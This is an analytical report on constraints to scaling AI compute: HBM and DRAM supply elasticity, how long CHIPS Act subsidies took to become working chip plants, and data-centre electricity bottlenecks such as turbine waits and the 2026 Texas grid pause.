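HBM takes up more factory capacity than its share of the memory market suggests. In 2024 Micron told investors that HBM took about three times as many wafers to make as the same amount of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, on the same process. One reason is that an HBM die is larger than an ordinary die of the same capacity, because it needs room for the vertical connections that carry data through the stack. Another is that a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 98% chance of being attached correctly, only about 78% of stacks would work.

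Memory makers can increase HBM output quickly for a while without new factories by switching wafers from ordinary DRAM, but this leaves less memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Suppose they process 100 wafers, 80 for ordinary DRAM and 20 for HBM. If an ordinary wafer yields three units of memory and an HBM wafer yields one, total output is 260 units, including 20 of HBM. Switching 20 more wafers to HBM doubles HBM output but reduces total output by about 15%, to 220 units.

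Switching wafers from DDR, the memory used in servers and PCs, to HBM has become less attractive for manufacturers. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). DDR revenue rose by 500% over the same period. AI data centres need a lot of DDR too, especially for the processors that run AI agents, so moving wafers to HBM can ease a data centre's HBM shortage but worsen its DDR shortage.

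Chip designers can stretch the memory supply a little. Nvidia has reportedly changed some products from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). SK hynix's managers described such changes as a way to get more stacks, and so more AI chips, from the same amount of memory. Each chip may have less memory, although denser dies make up for part of the loss.

Larger increases have to come from new plants, and most of these are still some way off.

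| Plant | Product | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, South Korea | HBM4 | Maximum capacity by end of 2026 | 杨 |
| Micron's first new Idaho fab | Memory | First wafers in mid-2027 | TechRadar |
| SK hynix's first Yongin fab, South Korea | Memory | Production begins in 2027 | 董 |
| Another new SK hynix plant, costing $13 billion | Not stated | Operation begins in 2030 | Root.cz |

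*SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) gives the dates for M15X, TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) gives those for Idaho, and the Czech site Root.cz (2026) gives those for the $13 billion plant. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, announced in November 2025 that its next big plant, the fifth at Pyeongtaek, would start operating in 2028.

Counterpoint says that the main new fabs won't start until 2028, which seems to conflict with the dates for Idaho and Yongin. Part of the explanation may be that a plant that makes its first wafers in mid-2027 still has to qualify its products and ramp up, so it may not add much to world supply until 2028.

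SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would make DRAM at its M15X plant, and it expects the plant to reach maximum capacity about two years and eight months after the announcement. This was a comparatively favourable case because the plant stands beside existing fabs in Cheongju.

New plants also add less memory than they used to. SK hynix's managers told analysts in October that building more plants would not increase supply proportionally, because HBM takes more wafers and more processing, and because finer manufacturing processes no longer add as much memory per wafer as they once did. The company benefits if investors believe a glut is unlikely, but the wafer arithmetic above supports its point about HBM.

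How far supply will fall short is uncertain. Analysts' estimates reported in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* suggest that supply may meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Closing the gap would require output to grow by about 12% a year, while Counterpoint expected 7.5%. But Counterpoint Research (2026) projected that DRAM production would grow by 24% in 2026. The two Counterpoint figures probably measure different things, perhaps factory capacity in one case and the amount of memory in the other.

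### How much more memory a higher price buys

Recent DRAM sales allow a rough estimate of short-run supply elasticity. Revenue rose 24.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $192.6 billion, according to the research firm TrendForce's figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped about 4% more memory, measured in bits. Since revenue is price times quantity:

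price change = 1.245 ÷ 1.04 − 1 ≈ 19.7%

elasticity = 4% ÷ 19.7% ≈ 0.2

If that figure held for additional demand, buyers who spent 10% more on DRAM would get about 1.6% more memory, because the price would rise 8%.

Press coverage often makes the gap between revenue and shipment growth look much larger. TechRadar, for example, compares a 369% rise in DRAM revenue over a year with a 4% rise in shipments over a single quarter. Pairing those figures would give an elasticity of about 0.01, roughly eighteen times too low. The yearly revenue figure itself looks sound, since TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) put revenue a year earlier at $41.4 billion, which implies a rise of about 365%.

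The estimate of 0.2 also combines two firms' data, and they may not define the market in the same way. Small errors matter too. If shipments had really grown by 3%, the elasticity would be about 0.14, and with 5% it would be about 0.27. The results for other suppliers, products and periods vary even more:

| Product and quarter | Change in quantity | Change in average price | Rough elasticity | Source |
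|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | +4% | +19.7% | 0.2 | Evertiq; IT之家 |
| All NAND, third quarter of 2026 | +6% | +16% | 0.4 | Choi |
| Samsung's DRAM, fourth quarter of 2025 | Low single digits | About +40% | About 0.1 or less | I-Connect007 |
| Micron's DRAM, fourth quarter of 2025 | About −4% | About +17% | Below zero | Evertiq |

The figures for NAND, the memory used for storage, have the advantage of coming from one research firm (Choi, 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*). DRAM figures for the second quarter of 2026 also point to low supply elasticity. Revenue jumped 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

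None of these figures cleanly measures supply elasticity, because that would require knowing how much the makers would have shipped if prices had stayed the same. Micron, for example, shipped less as prices rose, possibly because it had little left in stock or had changed what it was making.

Memory manufacturers would probably have shipped more for most of 2026 even if prices had not risen. Most of the memory that new equipment produced in the third quarter came from machines ordered long before, and manufacturers regularly move to denser processes whatever the price of memory. If three of the four percentage points of growth would have happened anyway, higher prices produced only one point, and the elasticity of supply was about 0.05.

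The fourth quarter could make the problem more obvious. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. TrendForce expects average DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise by 15–20%. If both forecasts are right, the same calculation gives SK hynix an elasticity above one. But much of the increase in shipments would probably come from the M15X fab, which the company announced about a year and a half before prices began rising sharply.

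Other errors go in the opposite direction. The average price rises when makers sell more HBM4 and less cheap memory, even if each product's price stays the same, so the calculation may overstate the price increase. Counting bits understates factory activity, because switching to HBM uses more wafers to make fewer bits. Long-term agreements now cap prices on nearly half of purchases, which keeps average prices below what a new buyer would have to pay.

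An elasticity of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable working figure over a few months, though the true response to extra demand may well be smaller. The elasticity could be higher for HBM alone, since makers can shift wafers from other memory, but no public data separates HBM prices and quantities well enough to check.

### From months to years

Even a year is a short time for expanding memory supply. NAND revenue roughly quintupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by 14%. Simple percentages are misleading for changes this large, but a ratio of logarithms gives an elasticity of about 0.09. For DRAM, combining TrendForce's yearly revenue figures with Counterpoint's projected 24% growth in production gives about 0.16. That projection dates from January 2026 and covers a calendar year, so the DRAM estimate is only a rough check, but it doesn't suggest that supply responded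 much more over a year than over a quarter.

Supply should respond much more over three to five years, as new plants open. SK hynix plans to raise its capital spending substantially in 2027. Nobody can estimate the long-run elasticity from the current boom, since most of the factories it encouraged have not opened. Packaging suggests that supply can grow enormously where plants are cheap and don't depend on EUV machines. Memory and logic will probably respond less, although TSMC's new 3-nanometre plants show that two years can be enough to increase supply significantly.

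A new public buyer would also find much of the future output already reserved. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company says it has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 if deals still under negotiation are included, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Its customers want more than twice what it can currently supply.

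Paying for extra factories might not change much if their owners already have enough money. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, which is more than TSMC's entire capital budget for the year. It is therefore unlikely to lack cash for new plants. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because of technical difficulty and long construction times. Chipmakers may also be afraid of overbuilding, in which case a promise to buy their output could increase supply more than a grant would.

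The benefit of public spending depends heavily on when the shortage ends. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School points out that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived, and he expects that supply in late 2027 or 2028, according to TechRadar. If he is right, a memory plant that a government funds in early 2027 could open after the shortage is over. If SK hynix is right, the plant's output would still be badly needed for one or two years.

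## How long CHIPS Act subsidies took to become working factories

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022. By early December 2026, no leading-edge plant started after that date was making chips in volume. TSMC's first Arizona plant and one of Intel's Arizona plants were producing in volume, but the companies had broken ground on both in 2021. The Act is the best recent case of a state spending money on a chip bottleneck, but it is an imperfect test because Congress mainly wanted a larger share of the world's chips to be made in the United States. A programme designed purely for speed might have been faster.

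### Grants, loans and a tax credit

The Commerce Department negotiates each grant and loan separately. TSMC's award is up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three plants costing more than $65 billion, according to *TSMC Arizona* by NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the programme. The grant covers about a tenth of the cost. Commerce pays it out as TSMC meets construction, production and commercial milestones, so the company has to provide most of the money first.

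The tax credit involves no negotiation. It originally repaid 25% of a company's spending on eligible buildings and machines, and in 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for those put into use from 2026 onward. If all of TSMC's $65 billion qualified, the credit would be worth about $16 billion even at 25%, well over twice the grant. Companies generally receive the credit once the building or machine is in use.

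Under the 2025 rules, a company must start construction before the end of 2026 to qualify. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on 4 December (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026), and the deadline may partly explain the timing. TSMC gave no production date for the plant.

### From the law to the first payment

TSMC was one of the first large applicants to get through the process.

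| Stage | Date | Months after the law |
|---|---|---|
| The Act becomes law | 9 August 2022 | 0 |
| Commerce invites applications for factories | 28 February 2023 | 7 |
| Commerce and TSMC agree preliminary terms | 8 April 2024 | 20 |
| Final award | 15 November 2024 | 27 |
| First payment | By the end of 2024 | Under 29 |

Intel received its final award on 26 November, and Micron, SK hynix and Samsung received theirs between 10 and 20 December. The lag from law to award was 27 months for TSMC and Intel and 28 months for the other three. Commerce made these five big awards in five weeks, which probably had something to do with the change of president in January 2025 and suggests that it could have moved faster earlier.

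### Where the plants stand

TSMC (2022) planned to start production at its first Arizona plant in 2024 and at a second in 2026. The first plant met that date and was producing in volume at about the time Commerce signed the award. The second was delayed, and the award listed it for 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The target is now the third quarter of 2027.

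The second plant will make 3-nanometre chips, although Focus Taiwan describes it as a 2-nanometre plant. GeekRadar reports that TSMC's status page lists the 3-nanometre process, and ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline* reports that Wei confirmed it in April. The confusion probably comes from an earlier NIST announcement, made when TSMC planned to produce both kinds there. The final award lists only 3-nanometre chips for the second plant, and 2-nanometre chips for the third.

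Samsung installed the first machines at its factory in Taylor, Texas, in April 2026, nearly two years late, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung's Taylor fab nears production as Tesla adds third chip order*. The newspaper expected the factory to produce chips by the end of the year. Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, expected only trial runs by then and commercial production in 2027.

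Micron (2026) expects the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027 and from a second one there in late 2028. It poured its first concrete in New York in July 2026. Production in New York will start in 2030 according to Verdict's *Micron breaks ground on $100bn megafab project in US*, but in 2029 according to 박 (2026), *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*. The 2029 date may be the newer plan, because 박's article came out on the day Micron announced that it was speeding up its US investments.

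SK hynix broke ground on its Indiana plant in August 2026, twenty months after its final award. It plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2029 (CNA, *SK Hynix to start AI chip volume production in Indiana in 2029*), about a year later than first planned (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US*).

Intel's Ohio project has slipped the most. ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio* reported in February 2025 that the first plant, originally due in 2025, would open in 2030 or 2031. Intel installed the project's first major structural truss in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*.

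| Plant | Announced | Construction began | Output first planned | Output now expected | Final award to output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | May 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | In volume since late 2024 | About zero | TSMC; GeekRadar |
| TSMC Arizona, second | December 2022 | By December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 2¾ years | TSMC; Focus Taiwan |
| Samsung Taylor | November 2021 | Late 2022 | 2024 | 2027 | 2–3 years | The Korea Herald; Wang |
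| Micron Idaho, first | September 2022 | September 2022 | 2025 | Mid-2027 | About 2½ years | Micron |
| Micron New York, first | October 2022 | January 2026 | Late 2020s | 2029 or 2030 | 4–6 years | Verdict; 박 |
| SK hynix Indiana | April 2024 | August 2026 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2029 | About 4⅔ years | CNA; Tom's Hardware |
| Intel Ohio, first | January 2022 | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | 5–7 years | ABC News; Asianet Newsable |

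The plants with the shorter lags in the table were well under construction when Commerce signed the awards. Even the second TSMC plant and the Idaho plant will have taken about five years from when the CHIPS Act became law.

Two other subsidised sites are already producing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, Intel makes its most advanced chips at Fab 52 in Arizona, and the neighbouring Fab 62 should start production by the end of 2028. Micron began making a newer generation of memory in Virginia in May 2026, but it did so by upgrading an existing plant.

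### What caused the delays

The longest delays came from weak demand for particular companies' chips, even during a global chip shortage. Intel ties the pace of work in Ohio to customer orders, and its current chief executive slowed construction because he thought the company had invested too much too soon, according to WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). Intel had put more than $5 billion into the site by the end of 2025. Intel's manufacturing division lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and most of its revenue came from Intel itself.

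Samsung had a similar problem until it found a customer in Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion supply deal in July 2025. Samsung then sped up work at its Taylor factory, according to *Samsung secures key operation approval for $37B Taylor factory* (Lee, 2026). Only 50–60% of the chips from its 2-nanometre process are usable so far, compared with 80–90% for TSMC, according to industry estimates in The Korea Herald. At the midpoints of those ranges, a Samsung wafer produces about a third fewer good chips than a TSMC wafer with the same number of dies.

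Federal paperwork was slow, but it's hard to find a plant that it delayed for long. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and Micron all started building at least one plant before they had an award, and SK hynix waited a long time to start building after getting its award. Uncertainty about the money may have made some companies more cautious, but that effect is hard to separate from their doubts about demand.

Environmental review mattered more in New York. Micron broke ground in Idaho within weeks of announcing its plant there, but took more than three years to do so in New York, where the environmental review ended only in late 2025. The two projects would make the same kind of product and shared one federal grant of about $6.1 billion, but comparing them overstates the effect of the review, because Micron also chose to put its second Idaho plant ahead of New York. Permits also held up TSMC, at least briefly.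 It started building its third Arizona plant within hours of getting permission, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

Labour shortages caused a shorter delay. In July 2023 TSMC warned that it had too few skilled workers to install machines at its first Arizona plant, so production would slip to 2025. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and production began in late 2024 after all.

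Equipment is probably now what limits how soon TSMC's second plant can start production. TSMC finished the structure in 2025, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that machines would start arriving only in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC spent part of that gap fitting out the building, and part of it may reflect the old 2028 schedule, which TSMC moved up only in January 2026.

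American subsidies cannot shorten the delay caused by Taiwan's restrictions on making TSMC's most advanced chips abroad. Lee reports that these restrictions will keep 2-nanometre production in Taiwan until at least 2028.

### The same company in Taiwan

TSMC builds 3-nanometre plants in both places, so they can be compared fairly directly. In April 2026, TrendForce reported TSMC's plan for the first new Tainan plant, and TSMC announced another in October.

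| TSMC plant | Publicly announced | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | May 2020 | Late 2024 | About 4½ years |
| Arizona, second | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 4¾ years |
| Tainan, first new 3-nanometre plant | April 2026 | First half of 2027 | 9–14 months |
| Tainan, further 3-nanometre plant | October 2026 | First half of 2028 | 15–20 months |

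The Tainan intervals are too short to be full construction times. TSMC must have started work on the first plant well before April 2026, since building a new shell alone usually takes about a year. The Arizona intervals include delays that TSMC chose, and the first also includes the time it took to set up where the company had no other plants. The true difference in building speed is therefore smaller than the roughly threefold gap between the second Arizona plant and the further Tainan plant, but it is very likely still large.

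TSMC may be getting faster at building plants in Arizona. It broke ground on its third plant there in April 2025 and plans to move machines in from September 2027, according to Chen. If installing and qualifying them takes 9–11 months, as expected at the second plant, production could start in mid-2028, a little over three years after construction began. However, TSMC officially promises production only "by the end of the decade", and a newer process could take longer to qualify. Production quality in Arizona doesn't seem to be a problem, since the first plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

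### Whether companies would have built anyway

Additionality is the share of public spending that pays for things that would not have happened without it. The dates in the table suggest that additionality was well below 100% for the CHIPS Act. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all announced their projects before the Act became law. Samsung and Intel started construction about two years before their awards, and TSMC about three and a half years before.

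However, companies can respond to a subsidy before it exists. TSMC expected federal support when it chose Arizona in 2020. Intel appears to have delayed its Ohio groundbreaking in 2022 to pressure Congress to pass the Act, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *Intel once again delays its long-awaited Ohio chip fabrication facilities*. The delay could mean that Intel's decision to build depended on the subsidy, or that Intel wanted Congress to believe it did.

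The company executives who credit the Act also have an interest in it. KIVI's *Everything you need to know about Micron's massive Boise manufacturing expansion* reports that Micron's Scott Gatzemeier said the Act had sped up the Idaho project. He also said Micron had lobbied for the law and that the site made "a tremendous amount of sense" because its headquarters and researchers were already there. Micron might well have built in Idaho without a grant, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

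Independent estimates of how much investment the Act caused are hard to find, and most published evaluations don't measure this. The Greater Phoenix Economic Council, in an analysis TSMC cites, estimates that the first three plants will bring Arizona $1.4 billion in tax revenue over 13 years. The Commerce Department also uses the council's figures for construction jobs. Both the tax and job figures cover the whole $65 billion project, including whatever TSMC would have built without a subsidy.

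TSMC's later expansion is hard to attribute to the grants. Its Arizona plan grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in July 2026, while the grant in its 2024 award was $6.6 billion, or 2.5% of the new total. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the last $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC emphasises demand from American customers. The tax credit probably also helped, because it grows with a company's spending and the grant is capped.

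Demand explains the changes in schedule better than the grants do. TSMC, Samsung and Micron all sped up when customers wanted more chips, while Intel, which had the largest grant of the five, slowed down because it had too few customers. A government that wants a plant sooner may therefore get more from placing a firm order for its chips than from grants like the Act's, which help pay for construction but don't provide customers.

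For AGI, the more important question is whether the Act increased the world's chip supply or only moved production to the United States. About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona once the company completes the plants announced so far, according to the City of Phoenix. If TSMC would otherwise have installed the same lithography machines in Taiwan, the Arizona plants make the supply safer but no larger, and may delay it.

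### The government as Intel's shareholder

By early 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its $7.8 billion award. In August the government converted the unpaid $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a separate programme for military chips, into about 433 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, or roughly 10% of the company.

The revised agreement also dropped the construction targets Intel had to reach to receive the $5.7 billion, so the company got the money sooner. This helped Intel, which was short of money, but it removed one of the government's few means of speeding up the Ohio plant. The Ohio schedule was the same in October 2026 as in February 2025, six months before the conversion.

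The conversion has so far given taxpayers a large paper profit, as Intel's shares rose by more than 135% between the start of 2026 and October, according to Asianet Newsable. But the government received new shares for money it had already promised as a grant, so Intel's other shareholders lost part of the subsidy. Other chipmakers could be less willing to accept subsidies on the same terms, particularly those, such as TSMC, that can easily pay for their own plants.

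### How much of the capacity serves AI

Commerce doesn't appear to publish the share of subsidised capacity that makes AI chips, but the grants are a rough guide. Final awards totalled about $33 billion by January 2025. About 58% of that went to TSMC, Intel and Samsung, mostly for leading-edge logic, and about 19% went to Micron for memory. SK hynix's $458 million for packaging HBM was a little over 1%. Much of the rest went to older types of chips and to materials.

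Most leading-edge logic chips aren't for AI. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from TSMC's first Arizona plant in 2026. If those chips averaged 100 square millimetres and each wafer yielded about 600 good ones, they would use roughly 14,000 wafers a month, or 70% of the 20,000 a month that TSMC planned in 2020 for the site. This is a rough estimate, because the plant may be larger by now and Apple's smaller chips would use fewer wafers. Samsung's Taylor plant will make Tesla's AI5 chip, which is for robots and Tesla's own data centres.

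AI used about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025. If it took the same share of the subsidised logic plants' output, only about 6% of the grant money would have supported AI logic. The share will probably rise when the second Arizona plant opens, because it will use the same 3-nanometre process as Nvidia's newest chips. The memory grants are harder to divide between AI and other uses. Micron can use DRAM from Idaho in HBM, but its Virginia plant mainly serves cars, defence and industry.

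The subsidised packaging capacity will also arrive late. TSMC started early work on its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. SK hynix's Indiana plant will stack HBM, but Tom's Hardware reports that the memory wafers will come from South Korea, so the plant won't relieve a shortage of DRAM wafers.

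## Electricity for data centres: what money speeds up and what it does not

A developer that orders a large gas turbine today may not get it until 2030 or later. Smaller turbines arrive in one and a half to three years and cost more to run, but AI chips lose value so quickly that paying for expensive electricity is usually better than leaving them idle. Money can therefore get a data centre power sooner, as long as the authorities allow the site. In Texas, which has the fastest-growing data-centre market in the US, the grid operator stopped approving connections for large new sites in August 2026, and developers could not pay to get around the halt.

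### From a request to a live site

One gigawatt (GW) can power about 250,000 Texas homes on a very hot day, based on the grid operator's rule of thumb in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). A developer that wants this much power first sends a request to the local utility. Engineers then model the network with the new site added, mainly at peak demand, to find which lines would overload and which upgrades the site needs.

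Next, the utility or the developer builds a substation. Its transformers lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the site can use, and its circuit breakers cut the current when something fails. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order.

The grid also needs enough power plants. Its operators count only the capacity they can rely on when demand peaks, and they keep some of that in reserve in case plants break down. The capacity left after peak demand and the reserve is the headroom for new customers.

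A developer can also build its own plant on site, using gas turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. The plant needs a gas supply and an air-quality permit. It also needs spare machines, because the site may have no grid connection as a backup. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) compare these machines in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* and describe how AI companies turned to them. Their firm had forecast that AI's power demand in the United States would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to more than 28 GW in 2026, and they consider that forecast very accurate.

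### Waiting times and prices

Gas turbine makers have far more orders than they can fill soon. Worldwide orders rose from 58.2 GW in 2024 to 100.3 GW in 2025, according to Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Noble puts the wait at more than five years for a large turbine and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones.

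The manufacturers' dates are broadly similar. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and by December it was also selling slots for 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). Siemens Energy gave a shorter wait of three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027 as new factory capacity opens.

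Prices have risen for everyone. Noble reports that the average price went from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. But its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that new contracts cost only 10–20% more than at the end of 2025, like for like. Part of the larger increase may therefore come from buyers ordering a more expensive mix of equipment.

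Figures for transformer waits are less reliable. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, puts the wait at four or five years, up from 24–30 months before the AI boom. This figure is not a manufacturer's quote and probably describes the largest units. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50%, but only by 2030. S&P Global reports grid-connection queues of six years or more in key markets, so the wait elsewhere may be much shorter.

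| What the site needs | Wait in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | Three to more than five years | Penrod; The Vanguard USA |
| Large gas turbine from GE Vernova | Delivery in 2030–2032 | MarketBeat |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18–36 months | The Vanguard USA |
| Transformer | Four or five years | NYU DRI |
| Grid connection in the most crowded markets | Six years or more | S&P Global |

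These waits partly overlap, because a developer can order a transformer while engineers are still studying the connection. Ordering early is risky, since the study may show that the site needs different equipment.

### The case that power is the tightest limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more than chips or data do. The research firm SemiAnalysis supports this with a regional count of reliable power plants. It estimates that spare power capacity across the country is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. It also reports that utilities commonly promise data-centre operators, say, 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and other equipment will arrive late.

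NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and it blames power equipment. In late 2025, Microsoft had chips but no powered building to put them in, which is the clearest case of power or construction preventing a company from using hardware it already owned.

This is good evidence that power delays many sites, but it doesn't show that power determines how fast the whole industry grows. Developers often announce dates they are unlikely to meet. A memory shortage was also limiting chip production in late 2025, and more electricity would not have relieved it.

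The rapid growth of the largest sites suggests that there is no firm limit on power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of the institute's research, reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But those record sites belong to the developers with the most money, and smaller companies may have more trouble getting power.

### Local opposition

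Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). That was down from at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, according to the group's *Q1 2026*. Lost computing is hard to estimate from these figures because a short delay counts the same as a cancellation, and a developer may build the same project in another county.

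The fall between the two quarters doesn't necessarily mean that resistance is fading. Data Center Watch estimates that there are 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments have also started to act before developers propose anything, and links to a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres in New York and a temporary pause in Cleveland. A count of blocked projects would not include sites that nobody proposes because of a moratorium. The local restrictions that voters passed in November could have the same effect.

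Building a power plant on site still runs into the problem and can make it worse. Tom's Hardware reports protests over 59 unpermitted gas turbines that powered Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre. On-site power may therefore be fast partly because developers start before regulators have agreed, which would be harder to justify for a government project.

Companies can sometimes pay to reduce opposition to data centres. Meta has agreed to buy 7 GW from Entergy Louisiana for its Hyperion site, and the utility claims Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Payments like these address complaints about electricity bills, but they do less for neighbours who object to noise, water use or losing farmland.

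### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the Texas grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, responded the same day. It stopped both its first group study of large power users, known as Batch Zero, and power approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

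ERCOT sent 247 large projects and 214 medium-sized ones a survey of more than 250 questions about their water use, noise, finances and owners, as well as their demand for power. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that the questions went beyond what ERCOT needed for its connection decisions and might deter some developers from Texas. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

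Abbott ordered a second pause on 21 September, this time on environmental permits, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. This pause probably also affected developers that planned to avoid the grid, because gas plants need air permits from the same state agency. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November.

The grid pause appears to have lasted longer. The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT has until 10 December to report its findings, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. A developer with cash, chips and a finished substation could therefore have lost four months to the pause.

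### Why queue totals overstate demand

Projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid had requested more than 474 GW in August, more than five times the grid's record demand. About a tenth of the projects weren't data centres, but the total was nearly sixteen times the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Chip-makers could not come close to supplying enough chips for that much capacity within a few years.

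Queues grow this long because applying for a connection costs developers little money compared with going without one. A developer that wants one site can ask for power in several places and build wherever a utility first offers it, so several utilities may count the same future data centre. Others ask for more power than they need, or hope to get a connection and sell the site.

ERCOT's sorting of the queue in September gives a better idea of how many projects are ready to go ahead.

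| ERCOT's group | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier holds about 13% of the power in the table. Texas may build more than 66.4 GW, because some of the excluded projects may be real but not yet ready, or less, because ERCOT's placements were conditional. Even 66.4 GW is nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, so grid capacity would still be short if every weak request disappeared.

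Speculative requests also slow down serious ones, because engineers have to study them and may plan upgrades for sites that are never built. The staff of the state's utility commission have proposed a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the power they reserve. This would discourage speculative requests at little cost to the state, though it might also favour companies with more cash.

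### Paying for speed

Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI disagree that power is the main bottleneck. *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*, which they published in December 2025, calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". Epoch AI also expects that a national project would run short of chips before electricity.

The main argument for this view is that power makes up a small share of a data centre's cost. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7% of the total, so a developer could pay twice as much for it without raising the total much. A rough check on the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gives a similar share. The site should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW, according to the magazine Works in Progress. At Noble's price of $3,000 per kilowatt, 1.2 GW of turbines would cost $3.6 billion, or less than 9%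 of the site's cost.

The developer can then choose generators by how soon they can be delivered. Small turbines and piston engines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern plant, and fuel cells tend to cost more to buy. But a company can add them in batches and switch on part of the site early.

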